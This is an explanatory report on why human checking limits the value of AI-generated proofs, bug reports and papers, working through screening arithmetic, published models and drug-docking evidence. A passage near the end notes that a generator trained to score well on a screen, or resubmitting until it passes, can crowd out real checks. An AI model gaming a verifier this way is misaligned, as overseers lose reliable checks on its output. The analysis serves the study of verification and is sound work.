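# Human verification as the limit when AI systems produce more candidates than people can check

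## Why checking, rather than generating, sets the limit

Verification means establishing whether a result holds, such as whether a proof proves its theorem or whether a reported flaw in a program exists. It has always taken work, but for a long time few institutions had to ration it very carefully, because writing a proof or a paper took so much labour that reviewers could more or less keep up. AI systems can now produce plausible proofs, bug reports and research papers in minutes, while a person may still need days to find out whether one of them is right. The number of results that people can rely on then depends on how many they can check and which ones they choose to check.

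The economist Herbert Simon described the general problem in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). He argued that information uses up the attention of those who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." He therefore wanted new information systems to take in more than they give out, or to "listen and think more than they speak" (quoted on Garden Patch, a site of reading notes). A text generator with no filter falls very far short of Simon's standard.

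### Generate, screen, check, decide

Suppose an AI system generates 10,000 proofs in a month. One in a hundred is valid, but nobody knows which, and the available mathematicians have time to check 100 of them.

A *record* is any item that awaits judgment, such as a proof, an X-ray image or a journal abstract. Each proof is also a *candidate*, because an AI system produced it and it may be worthless. The 10,000 proofs are the *pool*, K, and the 100 checks for the same month are the *checking budget*, B. The *target cases* are the rare records worth finding, here the valid proofs. Their share of the pool, 1%, is the *prevalence*, p.

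*Screening* is a quick, fallible look at every record, such as a grade from a second AI model or an editor's glance at the abstract. It yields a score or a pass or reject. A *check*, or verification, examines one record at length. It usually takes a person and far more effort, but it is much more reliable. Somebody then has to decide what to do with every record, including the ones that nobody checked. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) models the same two stages, a quick look at K records and a thorough one at B of them, and derives an upper limit on what the quick look can add.

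With no screen, the mathematicians may as well pick their 100 proofs at random, and they should expect to find one valid proof. Their *hit rate*, the share of checked records that are target cases, is then 1%, the same as the prevalence. Their *recall*, the share of all target cases that the whole process finds, is also 1%.

A screen that passes 90 of the 100 valid proofs and rejects 90% of the 9,900 invalid ones lets through 90 valid proofs and 990 invalid ones. One in twelve of these 1,080 is valid, so 100 checks should find about eight valid proofs, roughly eight times as many as checking at random. About 92 valid proofs would remain unfound. The screen rejects only ten of them, so its *false-rejection rate* (the share of target cases that it discards) is 10%. The other 82 pass the screen, but mathematicians don't get to them. Checking everything that passes would take nearly eleven times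 the 100 checks available.

Two further measures of a screen don't depend on the budget. *AUC* is the chance that the screen scores a random target case above a random other record, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The screen in the example has a high AUC, 0.9 if ties count as half, but eleven of every twelve proofs that pass it are invalid. *Screening information*, J, is the average number of bits that the screen's score provides about whether a record is a target case. The example screen provides about 0.025 bits per record, while a perfect screen would provide about 0.08. Even the perfect figure is small because, when 99% of records are invalid, there is little uncertainty about any one of them.

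Accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a screen is. If only 100 of 10,000 proofs are valid, a screen that rejects all of them is 99% accurate but finds no valid proofs. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) warn against accuracy for this reason in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They ask that a screen first keep its false-rejection rate under a set limit, then reject as many invalid candidates as it can.

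Searching for rare valid items among junk is *discovery*. In *inspection*, most records are sound and the targets are the rare faults. Suppose the 10,000 records are code changes that an AI system wrote, and 100 of them have a serious bug. The arithmetic is the same, so 100 random checks should find one bug. A screen "rejects" a record when it drops it from the queue for checking, so a false rejection in inspection is a faulty code change that was dropped because it looked harmless. The harm is different, however. When a discovery is missed, its benefit is lost, usually without anyone knowing, whereas a missed bug goes into use.

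### What happens to the records nobody checks

In either situation, 9,900 of the 10,000 records go unchecked. The *default action* is what an institution does with the unchecked records, whether it accepts them, rejects them or leaves them waiting. The table gives the expected outcome of 100 random checks a month for 10,000 records and for 20,000.

| Default action | Discovery (1% valid) | Inspection (1% faulty) |
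|---|---|---|
| Accept | 9,801 invalid results accepted, rising to 19,701 | 99 faults accepted, rising to 199 |
| Reject | 99 valid results lost, rising to 199 | 9,801 sound records lost, rising to 19,701 |
| Wait | 9,900 records undecided, rising to 19,900 | 9,900 records undecided, rising to 19,900 |

If the two kinds of mistake do about the same harm, an institution should reject by default in discovery and accept by default in inspection. Even then, its losses double when volume doubles, and it may not notice. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical study of institutions such as patent offices that take submissions from anyone, gives the number of undetected errors in a period as Vp(1 − d), where V is the volume, p is the share of submissions with an error, and d is the chance that review detects an error. The institution sees only the Vpd errors that review detects. In the inspection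 example, d is 1% when there are 10,000 code changes and 0.5% when there are 20,000, so reviewers find one bug a month both before and after the increase. Twice as many bugs go into use, but the institution's own figures don't change.

Acceptance can also become the default without anyone choosing it. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who are allowed less time for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are on average less likely to be valid.

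If work arrives faster than reviewers can do it, the backlog grows without bound, so waiting is a less careful option than it looks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has had this problem with its National Vulnerability Database, in which analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to public reports of software flaws. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The analysts processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog that had begun in early 2024. In April 2026, the agency moved every backlogged entry from before March 2026 into a category named "Not Scheduled". Users can write in to ask for an entry to go back in the queue, but without such a request, this kind of waiting is hard to tell from rejection.

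The NIST case shows that a queue can grow even in a year of record productivity. It is an imperfect match because NIST's analysts describe flaws more than they test whether the flaws exist, and the agency does not attribute the surge to AI.

### How fast the checked share falls

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, puts the squeeze into one formula. Gan, an economist, separates execution, which produces a first version of some output, from evaluation, which judges whether the output is correct. If a machine can do a share m of the checking at any volume, then

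checked share = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity ÷ human load),

up to a maximum of 1. The human load is the number of candidates times the human effort that each one takes. Gan's illustration sets m at 0.2 and lets human capacity cover half the load. The checked share is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the volume of candidates doubles, capacity covers only a quarter of the load, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Further growth pushes it down towards 0.2, the part that machines handle, and never below. With m equal to 1, volume ceases to matter. (A doubling is a large increase but not a fanciful one: among preprint authors who took up language models, Naito reports, output rose by between 24% and 89%.)

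The formula covers only capacity. It doesn't give an error rate for the unchecked output or show which candidates to check, and it assumes that each check stays equally thorough. Gan found that this assumption may fail at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The number of reviews per paper has held at about four since 2021, so a simple count would show no shortage. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in their judgments. This is what one would expect if reviewers under pressure spent less time on each paper instead of turning papers away, though the pattern could have other causes.

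Greater accuracy can reduce the error rate without reducing total harm if volume also grows. Naito gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half, since 3 × ½ = 1.5. An agency that once made 20 harmful approvals in 1,000 applications now makes 30 in 3,000. To hold the harm steady, the error rate would have to fall by the same factor by which volume rises, here to a third.

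These figures are hypothetical, and the example counts only bad approvals. The same agency presumably approves about three times as many sound applications, and most people would accept that trade-off where a bad approval does modest damage. Naito restricts the argument to fields where errors can cause severe or irreversible harm, and in those fields it seems right to consider the number of failures rather than their rate.

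### Two cost curves

So far the growth in volume has been a supposition. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a reason to expect that it will continue to outrun checking. They compare the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of verifying the outcome:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

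Doubling computing power halves the cost of generating candidates but doesn't change the cost of checking them, which depends on the feedback delay and on experts' wages. The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether an outcome was good, which is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. Experienced experts can shorten the delay by predicting the outcome, but they also charge more. If their wages rise faster than their speed, verification becomes more expensive as the verifiers improve.

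If generation gets cheaper faster than checking does, checking eventually accounts for most of the total cost. Suppose a proof costs $100 to generate and $100 to check, or $200 in total. If generation becomes a thousand times cheaper and checking doesn't change, the total falls to $100.10, and further progress in generation can save at most ten cents per proof.

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the difference between the share of tasks that machines can do economically and the share that people can afford to verify. Inside the gap, a firm can gain by using unverified output while much of the risk falls on others, which gives it a profit motive to accept output by default.

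The two equations are assumptions, and the conclusion follows largely from leaving computing power out of the second. Yet Catalini and colleagues themselves acknowledge that better "observability" (tools that condense an AI system's behaviour into signals an expert can take in) would shorten the feedback delay, and these tools run on computing power. The model therefore explains why the gap would widen if human time stayed essential to verification, but it cannot establish that human time will stay essential.

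Human capacity to check work could even shrink. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, and Gan, like Catalini and colleagues, worries that AI will take over the junior tasks that future reviewers would have practised on. Gan argues that the shortage would appear only after the affected generation reached senior roles, and nobody has yet been able to test this prediction.

### Whether machines can do the checking

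One objection, which has some merit, is that AI will automate checking as it has automated generating. Nie and colleagues note that checking a solution can be easier than finding one, since a solver must search among many approaches while a checker need only follow one. They report that their automated checker found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints they ran it on. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that avoiding AI is sure to fail because human capacity stays fixed while the number of claims grows. It proposes that AI systems carry out concrete audits, such as running a paper's code and repeating its experiments from different random starting points, instead of imitating a reviewer's opinions.

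Audits of that kind suggest that the reply first needs a standard of correctness that a machine can apply. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) assumes, rather than finds, that human effort grows in proportion to the size of a task. In its model, a better AI system reduces the effort per unit of work, but twice the work still takes twice the effort. The exception is work where software tests or formal proofs settle what counts as correct, because the human effort of verification need not grow with output there. Somebody must still write the standard, though, and tests that omit an important case will pass code that gets that case wrong.

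An automated checker must also make different mistakes from the generator. Catalini and colleagues argue that an AI system and an AI auditor with the same assumptions will have the same blind spots. In the earlier example of 100 faulty code changes, a checker that misses a tenth of them at random leaves 10 in place. But if 60 of the faulty changes come from a false assumption built into both the generator and the checker, the checker misses all 60 and a tenth of the other 40, which leaves 64. The code changes that pass look equally clean in both cases. In an interview with Murray in *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini described the result as a false sense of confidence.

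Only an outside check can distinguish the 10 from the 64, and for now that generally means people examining a sample of what the machine passed. The precision of a random sample depends on its size and on how rare the errors are, and hardly at all on the size of the pool, so a fixed number of human checks can support trust in a very large pool. Liang's view that even learning how far to trust a machine takes effort in proportion to its output therefore seems too pessimistic. However, rare errors require large samples, and people would have to start again with each new version of the generator or the checker.

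Naito objects instead that a probabilistic checker must itself be verified, and that an official who approves something because an unverified checker passed it certifies what nobody has reviewed. This does not seem to require an endless series of checkers, because people who have measured a checker's error rate on the relevant kind of record have verified it well enough for most purposes. Better engineering will not settle whether a court or a regulator would accept that measurement in place of a human review.

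Under Gan's formula, machines would have to do 47% of the checking, up from 20%, to keep the checked share at 0.6 while volume doubled. They would have to do 60% to keep it there however much volume grew.

Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution, not verification, once a machine can carry it out against a clear measure, such as a software test. By this definition verification can never be automated, which protects their thesis too well from the objection that human verification is a limit only until someone automates it. Evidence can still show how much checking machines cannot do in a given field, and whether that amount shrinks as quickly as the number of candidates grows. In mathematics, a computer can go through a formal proof line by line, so people may have little left to check beyond whether the formal statement is the one they meant. In drug development, the decisive check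 is a clinical trial, which would take years even if an AI system designed the perfect drug in seconds.

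## How much automated screening can add to a fixed number of checks

As long as people do the final checking, a screen can help only by changing which candidates they check. In the example of 10,000 proofs and 100 checks, a simple pass-or-reject screen raised the expected yield from one valid proof to about eight. A more accurate screen would raise it further. A larger pool might too, and an AI system can write another 90,000 proofs at little cost. An institution that can afford only one of these improvements needs to know which would raise the yield more, and what limits each has.

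### The model and its upper limit

*Epistemic Throughput* models a decision-maker who screens K records and verifies at most B of them to learn an unknown fact, Θ. A share p of the records are informative, and verifying one of these yields I_ver bits about Θ on average. Verifying any of the rest yields nothing.

The model assumes that the records are independent, that nobody tries to game the screen, and that a check always shows correctly whether a record was informative. It also assumes that the score carries no information about Θ. The score can point to a record worth reading, but somebody has to read the record to learn anything about Θ from it.

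You measures progress by log-loss, a penalty equal to −log₂ of the probability that the decision-maker gave to the truth. Someone who gave the truth a probability of one half pays one bit, and someone who gave it one eighth pays three. The gain from a round of screening and checking is the resulting fall in expected log-loss, or in other words the number of bits learned about Θ. The main theorem limits this gain:

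gain ≤ I_ver × (Bp + √((ln 2 ÷ 2) × J × K × B))

The first term, Bp, is the number of informative records that random checking would find. The square root is the most that screening can add, and it is zero when J is zero, because a score with no information is no better than choosing records at random. You calls the formula the JaKoB scaling law after the letters under the root. If the limit were always reached, quadrupling either the pool or the information in the score would double the contribution from screening.

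In the running example, the valid proofs are the informative records. Dividing the formula by I_ver then gives a limit on the expected number of valid proofs among those checked, which is easier to picture than a number of bits. This leaves out a little, because the model doesn't count what a mathematician learns from finding an error in a proof.

The paper has had little visible outside scrutiny. The review posted with it comes from an automated "AISTATS Agent", on a platform with which You is affiliated. The proof is short enough to follow by hand.

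### Why the limit holds

Only informative records add to the gain, each by at most I_ver bits on average. The gain therefore can't exceed I_ver times the expected number of hits. The remaining step is to find an upper bound on the hit rate, q.

The decision to check a record depends on its score, and perhaps on chance and the scores of other records, but the other records are independent of this one. Knowing that a record was chosen therefore gives no more information about its type than its score does. Averaged over the whole pool, the choice gives at most J bits per record.

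These bits can, however, be concentrated in the small share of the pool that people check. The standard measure of how far a hit rate q has moved from the prevalence p is the relative entropy,

D(q, p) = q log₂(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)),

which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The information in the choice is the average of this quantity over checked and unchecked records, weighted by their shares of the pool. Since neither part can be negative, the checked part alone is at most J. Dividing by the checked fraction, B ÷ K, gives D(q, p) ≤ JK ÷ B.

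Pinsker's inequality, a general result in information theory, then limits the difference in probabilities, q − p, to √((ln 2 ÷ 2) × D(q, p)), where D(q, p) is the relative entropy. Combining the two inequalities limits the hit rate to p + √((ln 2 ÷ 2) × JK ÷ B), and multiplying this limit by B and I_ver gives the theorem.

A weak screen for the proofs, with an AUC of 0.60 and normally distributed scores, provides about 0.0009 bits per record (own arithmetic, as are the other figures for the running example below). People check one proof in 100, so the relative entropy among the checked proofs can be at most about 0.09 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, the hit rate can then exceed the base rate by at most 0.18, which limits it to 19%.

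### Checking the highest scores

The theorem covers every way of choosing records, including bad ones. You also proves an exact result about which way is best. To find as many informative records as possible, the decision-maker should check the B records most likely to be informative.

Checking the B records with the highest probabilities gives the most expected hits, because the expected number of hits is the sum of the probabilities of the records checked. If four proofs have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 of being valid and there is time for two checks, checking the first two gives an expected 0.40 hits, and every other pair gives fewer. The rule works in pools of any size, and the probabilities don't have to be accurate as long as the scores put the records in the right order. If some checks take more work than others, or some hits are worth more, an institution should rank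 the records by payoff instead.

Drug discovery offers some evidence that real scores can support the rule. In *docking*, a computer program estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein, and chemists then make and test a few of the best-scoring molecules. According to the review *G protein-coupled receptors*, Lyu and colleagues docked 138 million molecules against a dopamine receptor and found that the hit rate fell almost steadily as the scores worsened. Human inspection led to more potent molecules but didn't raise the hit rate.

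### The limit beside an exact calculation

The best possible yield can be calculated from the distribution of scores. Suppose the scores of invalid proofs follow a normal distribution, and those of valid proofs follow the same distribution shifted upwards. The size of the shift determines the AUC, and an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a shift of 1.81 standard deviations. A cut-off 2.44 standard deviations above the average score of invalid proofs then selects 73 invalid proofs and 27 valid ones, which uses all 100 checks.

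The table repeats this calculation for four screens. The pool has 10,000 proofs in every column except the last, where it has 100,000. In both cases, 1% of the proofs are valid. All the entries are this report's own calculations.

| AUC | J (bits per record) | Valid proofs found in 100 checks | You's limit | Limit without Pinsker's inequality | Found with a tenfold pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
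| 0.60 | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 19 | 6 | 3.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.010 | 12 | 60 | 27 | 24 |
| 0.90 | 0.022 | 27 | 89 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.95 | 0.035 | 42 | over 100 | 62 | 88 |

Every screen's yield is well below the limit. For the weakest screen, the limit is eight times the true yield. For the strongest, it exceeds the number of checks, so it doesn't constrain the yield. The limit is correct but would be a very poor forecast. It can also be used to calculate the minimum number of checks needed for a desired result. To find ten valid proofs with the weakest screen, that minimum is 30 checks, but the number actually needed is about 510, compared with 1,000 when checking at random.

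Much of the slack comes from Pinsker's inequality, which has to hold for every prevalence and is most accurate near one half. When p is 1%, a small rise in the hit rate requires about 25 times the minimum relative entropy given by the inequality. Because the limit depends on the square root of the relative entropy, this step alone makes the limit on what a weak screen can add about five times too high. The fifth column of the table uses the relative entropy directly, without Pinsker's inequality. This lowers the limit for the weakest screen from 19 to about six, but the formula is too hard to solve mentally.

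Low prevalence also limits J, which can't exceed the entropy of p, the uncertainty about a record before screening. That entropy falls from 0.081 bits when 1% of the proofs are valid to 0.011 bits when 0.1% are, so an engineer can't hold J steady as the target cases get rarer. Even with J at its maximum, the limit on hits falls roughly in proportion to the square root of p, while the number of target cases falls in proportion to p. With a perfect screen and ten valid proofs in a pool of 10,000, the formula would permit 63 hits in 100 checks, although only ten are possible.

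You proves that the scaling law is tight only for screens so weak that J approaches zero, in pools that grow while B ÷ K stays fixed. Checking the highest scores then adds a number of hits proportional to √(JKB), as in the upper limit. The constant of proportionality can still differ greatly from the upper limit's, and in the proofs with normal scores it is about 19 times smaller.

Because the theorem fixes B ÷ K, it also doesn't show what most people would want to learn from the law, which is how the contribution from screening grows with the pool when the number of checks stays the same. If K and B always grow together, √(KB) grows in proportion to both, so the theorem in effect shows that doubling both the proofs and the mathematicians doubles what they find. This confirms the square root for J, but with a fixed number of checks, the contribution from screening usually doesn't grow with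 the square root of the pool.

J alone isn't enough to predict the yield. The pass-or-reject screen that found eight valid proofs has an AUC of 0.90 and a J of about 0.025 bits. The screen with normal scores has the same AUC and a slightly lower J, 0.022 bits, but finds 27. The pass-or-reject screen only separates 1,080 plausible proofs from 8,920 implausible ones, so the mathematicians have to pick 100 of the 1,080 at random. The screen with normal scores ranks all the proofs, so they can check the 100 ranked highest.

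### The top of the ranking

You makes this point through the tails of the score distribution. When checks are scarce, the gain from screening depends on the average score of the top B records, measured in standard deviations above the mean. With normal scores, which have a light tail, this average grows only as √(2 ln(K ÷ B)). Going from 100 records per check to 1,000 raises it from 2.7 to 3.4, about a quarter, because extreme scores are so rare that even a large pool has few of them.

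A distribution with a heavy tail produces more extreme scores. You's example is the Pareto distribution, which is often used for the sizes of cities and fortunes. In it, the share of records above a score x falls as a power of x. If the power is 4, the same tenfold increase in the pool raises the top average from 6.1 to 13.1. The gain grows as K to the power 1/ν, where ν is the exponent of the tail. The theorem requires ν to be greater than 3, so even with these heavy tails the gain grows more slowly than the square root of K in the headline formula.

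Suppose a screen recognises a quarter of the valid proofs with certainty but can't tell the rest from the invalid ones. Its AUC is only 0.625. A screen with normal scores and the same AUC would find three valid proofs in 100 checks, but this one finds 25 and perhaps one more by luck. With a pool ten times as large, it could fill all 100 checks with valid proofs. You's paper therefore advises designers to aim for occasional "clean hits" and not just a better average ranking. It also suggests doubling the pool to see whether the best few candidates get noticeably better, a test that needs no theory. If they don't, further screening will probably achieve little.

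The claim that light tails bring only a logarithmic gain needs more qualification than the paper's abstract gives it. The paper describes a record's score as an addition to its log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that it is informative, and assumes that this addition is tiny. A record's probability of being informative rises almost in proportion to its score only when the addition is tiny, because adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds.

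With an AUC of 0.90, a pool ten times as large lets the mathematicians raise their cut-off from 2.44 to 3.36 standard deviations. The odds that a proof is valid are more than five times as high exactly at the new cut-off as at the old one. The yield rises from 27 to 61, even though the scores are still normal, with a tail as light as before. The weak-screen formula implies that the screen's contribution would grow by a quarter, which would have raised the yield to only about 33. Such gains can't continue for long, because the hit rate can't exceed 100%.

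You's simulation fits this reading. It used 10,000 records, a prevalence of 1% and screens with AUCs from about 0.55 to 0.90. The gains followed the exact top-B formula closely, while the weak-screen formula underestimated them as the screens got stronger. The simulated scores came from the model's own assumptions, so the simulation tests the mathematics but not whether real screens behave this way.

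The pessimism is justified for a weak screen. At an AUC of 0.60, making the pool ten times larger raises the number of valid proofs found from 2.4 to 3.1. The weak screen would need a pool on the order of 10²⁵ proofs to find 27, the number that a screen with an AUC of 0.90 finds in the original pool.

### A better screen or a larger pool

Employers faced this trade-off when hiring long before AI. In *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, Taylor and Russell (1939) studied how much an aptitude test helps an employer who can hire only some applicants. They used three quantities: the share of employees who would be satisfactory without the test, the share of applicants hired, and the test's *validity*, which is the correlation between test scores and later performance. The first two correspond to p and B ÷ K. Taylor and Russell assumed that scores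 and performance are jointly normal and tabulated, for different values of these quantities, the share of new employees who would be satisfactory.

Taylor and Russell wanted to defend mediocre tests. A test with a validity of 0.50 was only 13% efficient by the usual formula of the time. They showed that if half of all applicants are satisfactory and the employer takes the best-scoring 30%, such a test raises the success rate from 50% to 74%. If the employer takes only the best-scoring 10%, the rate rises to 84%, so a modest screen is more useful when there are many candidates for each place.

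The same tables show that choosing from more applicants helps little when the screen is weak and few applicants are satisfactory. If 5% of applicants are satisfactory and the screen's validity is 0.10, the success rate is 7% whether the employer takes one applicant in ten or one in 20. With a validity of 0.90, taking one in 20 instead of one in ten raises the success rate from 43% to 64%. The tables go no lower than 5% for the share of applicants who are satisfactory or the share taken, so they don't cover the proofs, where both shares are 1%.

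Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, extended this kind of calculation to drug discovery, where successes are much rarer. They began by noting that, between the 1980s and 1990s, advances in chemistry let one chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules in a year, and that screening each molecule later became about ten times cheaper. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per approved drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

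In their model, each candidate has a screening score and an eventual outcome, such as success in human trials. They call the correlation between the two *predictive validity*. They varied both this correlation and *throughput*, the number of candidates screened for each one selected. In one version 1% of the candidates would succeed, and in the other only one in 100,000 would. For much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the hit rate more than screening ten times as many candidates. Higher throughput helped a lot when the correlation was high and hardly at all when it was very low.

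Scannell and Bosley think most people who work with such models would dismiss a change of 0.1 in correlation as noise but celebrate a tenfold increase in throughput. Their comparison of the two doesn't hold in every case, however. With 1% of candidates valid and 100 records for every check, as in the running example, a correlation of 0.4 gives 8.7 hits per 100 checks. Raising it to 0.5 gives 13, and a tenfold larger pool gives 14. With 10,000 records per check, the starting point is 21 hits, the better screen gives 35, and the larger pool gives 28 (own arithmetic). An institution whose pool is already enormous should therefore work on its screen next, while one with a decent screen and a small pool may do as well or better by generating more candidates.

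Scannell and Bosley found that combining several screens to raise validity was a poor substitute for using one good screen. They set each screen to pass a tenth of all candidates. A single screen with a correlation of 0.9 examined 14 candidates for each success it found. Two screens in a row with correlations of 0.7 needed 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 needed 70, because each additional stage throws out some good candidates. The combined screens also had a lower hit rate than the single screen.

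A second screen can reduce the hit rate if it agrees closely with the first but has little relation to the true outcome. Agreement between two AI reviewers is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate. Screens that make different mistakes raise the hit rate more, but they need a larger pool of candidates because few will score well on all of them.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that drug research became less productive because its best screens were no longer needed once they had led to good drugs. A disease model that predicts human responses well tends to produce such drugs, and researchers then move on to diseases whose models predict poorly. Scannell and Bosley's calculations show that a modest fall in the models' validity could cancel a huge gain in screening throughput. That makes the explanation plausible, but they didn't measure whether average validity had fallen.

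### What larger pools have done in practice

Docking gives more direct evidence about pool size. Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026), in *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, docked a library of 7 million molecules against one of the body's cannabis receptors, and later a library of 2.6 billion. They tested 34 molecules from the small library and found six that bound to the receptor, and tested 290 from the large one and found 49. The overall hit rate was about 17% both times, although the second library was about 370 times as large.

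The large library's hits were much better. Its best molecule bound to the receptor more than 14 times as strongly as the best from the small library. Several of its hits also changed the receptor's activity at low doses, whereas none from the small library had a measurable effect. Within the large library, hit rates rose as docking scores improved.

The equal hit rates are weak evidence that pool size doesn't matter. Six hits in 34 tests are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 34%. The two screens also targeted different shapes of the receptor, and the chemists chose varied molecules by eye instead of taking the top scorers. The difference in potency is harder to dismiss, although more than eight times as many molecules were tested from the large library, which gave it more chances to produce a highly potent one.

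*DrugGym* reports a more favourable result from a simulation. A discovery programme with a budget of 200 molecules succeeded 7% of the time with no extra scoring, and 73% of the time when it scored 20 molecules for every one it made. The effect is larger than the 20 to one ratio might suggest, and one likely reason is that a programme works in rounds. A better choice in one round gives the next a better starting point, a benefit that a model of a single batch leaves out.

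Scoring a huge pool also takes less computation than it used to. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* describes a method that searches outward from promising molecules instead of docking the entire library. In a library of 13.2 billion molecules, it recovered 80% of the top-scoring ones by docking 0.15% of the library. Full docking would have ranked these same molecules highest, so the method can't correct mistakes in the docking scores.

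All this assumes that the additional records are as good as the original ones. Taylor and Russell made the equivalent assumption about applicants, but it can easily be false for an AI system that has already submitted its best attempts. If the extra 90,000 proofs are all invalid, the yield of 100 checks at an AUC of 0.90 falls from 27 to about ten instead of rising to 61, because the highest-scoring invalid proofs displace valid ones (own arithmetic). Larger pools can also expose flaws in the screen. The review *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* warns that docking scores improve only logarithmically with library size while the risk of artifacts grows, so a screen may fail among the top-ranked candidates in a large pool.

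### Where the assumptions break

Records from one AI system are unlikely to be independent. If 10,000 proofs consist of 1,000 arguments with ten rewordings of each, the 100 highest scores may belong to versions of only ten arguments. The expected number of valid proofs could be unchanged, but the number of different discoveries would be far smaller. Mathematicians who check the proofs one at a time can skip the other nine versions when they find a fatal error in one, but in the model they choose all 100 proofs in advance. The model's own proof also relies on records revealing nothing about one another, which is false when they are copies.

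You excludes adversaries from the analysis but acknowledges that real ones could craft records to resemble the truth. When checks are scarce, an adversary needs few such records. With 100 checks for 10,000 records, someone who can write 100 worthless proofs that the screen scores above everything else will use up every check with only 1% of the pool. A generator trained to score well on the screen, or one that resubmits until it passes, has much the same effect without anyone intending harm.

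The model assumes that people check proofs without error, but they do make mistakes. If mathematicians accept 1% of the invalid proofs they read, then with a screen whose AUC is 0.60 they accept 2.4 valid proofs and about one invalid one. With an AUC of 0.90, more than 97% of the proofs they accept are valid (own arithmetic). Better screening therefore makes accepted results more reliable as well as more numerous, provided that the errors the screen misses aren't the same ones people miss.

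*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) examines a related case, in which a system makes many attempts at one task and submits a random one of those that a fallible verifier accepts. With few attempts, the system does almost as well as it would with a perfect verifier, but as the number of attempts grows, its success rate levels off. Suppose 1% of the attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts all of these along with 1% of the wrong ones. With ten attempts, the system succeeds 9.2% of the time, against 9.6% with a perfect verifier. With a thousand, it succeeds only about half the time, although at least one attempt is almost certain to be correct (own arithmetic). Running the verifier again helps only partly, because repeated verdicts on the same attempt aren't independent.

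Counting bits also ignores how useful the information is. Under log-loss, settling a question with even odds is worth one bit, whether the question concerns a minor lemma or the safety of a vaccine. You concedes that other goals, such as avoiding bad decisions or limiting false discoveries, may have different limits. For example, the larger library in the cannabinoid screens would have seemed to add nothing if the chemists had only counted hits and ignored how strongly the hits bound.

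## Building a screen that keeps the rare valid cases

An institution that can check only a fixed number of proofs wants to find as many valid ones as it can. Nie and colleagues cap false rejections first and only then reduce how much people have to read. Their objective suits an institution that can eventually read everything the screen passes and must not lose a discovery.

### Capping the losses first

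Accuracy can mislead even when a screen doesn't reject everything. Among the 10,000 proofs, a strict screen that rejects 99% of the invalid proofs and 90% of the valid ones is 98% accurate, but it keeps only ten of the 100 valid proofs. The milder pass-or-reject screen from the running example rejects 90% of the invalid proofs and 10% of the valid ones, so it keeps 90 valid proofs even though it is only 90% accurate.

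AUC can mislead too, because it averages over every possible cut-off, including many that nobody would use. With 100 checks, the screen that identifies a quarter of the valid proofs with certainty, and no others, easily beat a screen with normally distributed scores and the same AUC. But if the screen may lose only 5% of the valid proofs, the second does better, because it can reject 12% of the invalid proofs while the first can reject just 7% (own arithmetic). The result changes because a fixed number of checks covers only the top of the ranking, while a limit on losses depends on how few valid proofs fall at the bottom.

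In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the principle of setting a limit on one kind of error and then minimising the other. Nie and colleagues base their objective on this principle. They set a limit on the false-rejection rate (FNR) and maximise the *true-negative rate* (TNR), the share of invalid candidates that the screen rejects.

The human work that remains follows from counting what passes. Of all candidates, a share p(1 − FNR) is valid and passes, and a share (1 − p)(1 − TNR) is invalid and passes. People have to check both groups. Dividing their sum by the valid group gives

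checks per valid candidate kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) ÷ (p(1 − FNR)).

The 1 is the check of the valid candidate, and the fraction is the number of invalid candidates people check for each valid one. With p at 1% and no screen, people make 100 checks for each valid proof. The milder screen above reduces this to 1 + 0.099 ÷ 0.009 = 12. Halving the share of invalid proofs that pass, from 10% to 5%, would reduce it to 6.5, while eliminating false rejections would reduce it only to 10.9. If one proof in 1,000 were valid, the same milder screen would leave 112 checks for each valid proof.

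Minimising this ratio alone would be a mistake. The strict screen needs 10.9 checks per valid proof kept, compared with 12, but it discards 90 of the 100 valid proofs. The cap exists to rule out such a screen.

### Naming an error before rejecting

OSVERIFY, a method from Nie and colleagues, relies on a guess that finding a mistake in a proof is harder than checking one that has been reported. If someone reports that line 12 divides by zero, a checker only has to look at line 12 instead of searching the whole proof. The method uses separate language model calls to find mistakes and to check the reported ones.

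An *error proposer* first reads the problem and the full solution. It then splits the solution into halves and the halves into quarters, unless a part is too small to divide. It examines each part with the rest of the solution as context, for up to seven readings in total. For each suspected mistake, it records the passage, what is wrong with it and why the mistake would invalidate the solution. False alarms are acceptable at this stage because the aim is to miss as few mistakes as possible.

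An *error validator* then judges each suspected mistake 16 times, each time calling it not real, minor or substantial. The share of "substantial" verdicts is the suspected mistake's score, and the highest such score is the solution's score. OSVERIFY rejects the solution if its score reaches a chosen threshold, so a single confirmed serious error is enough.

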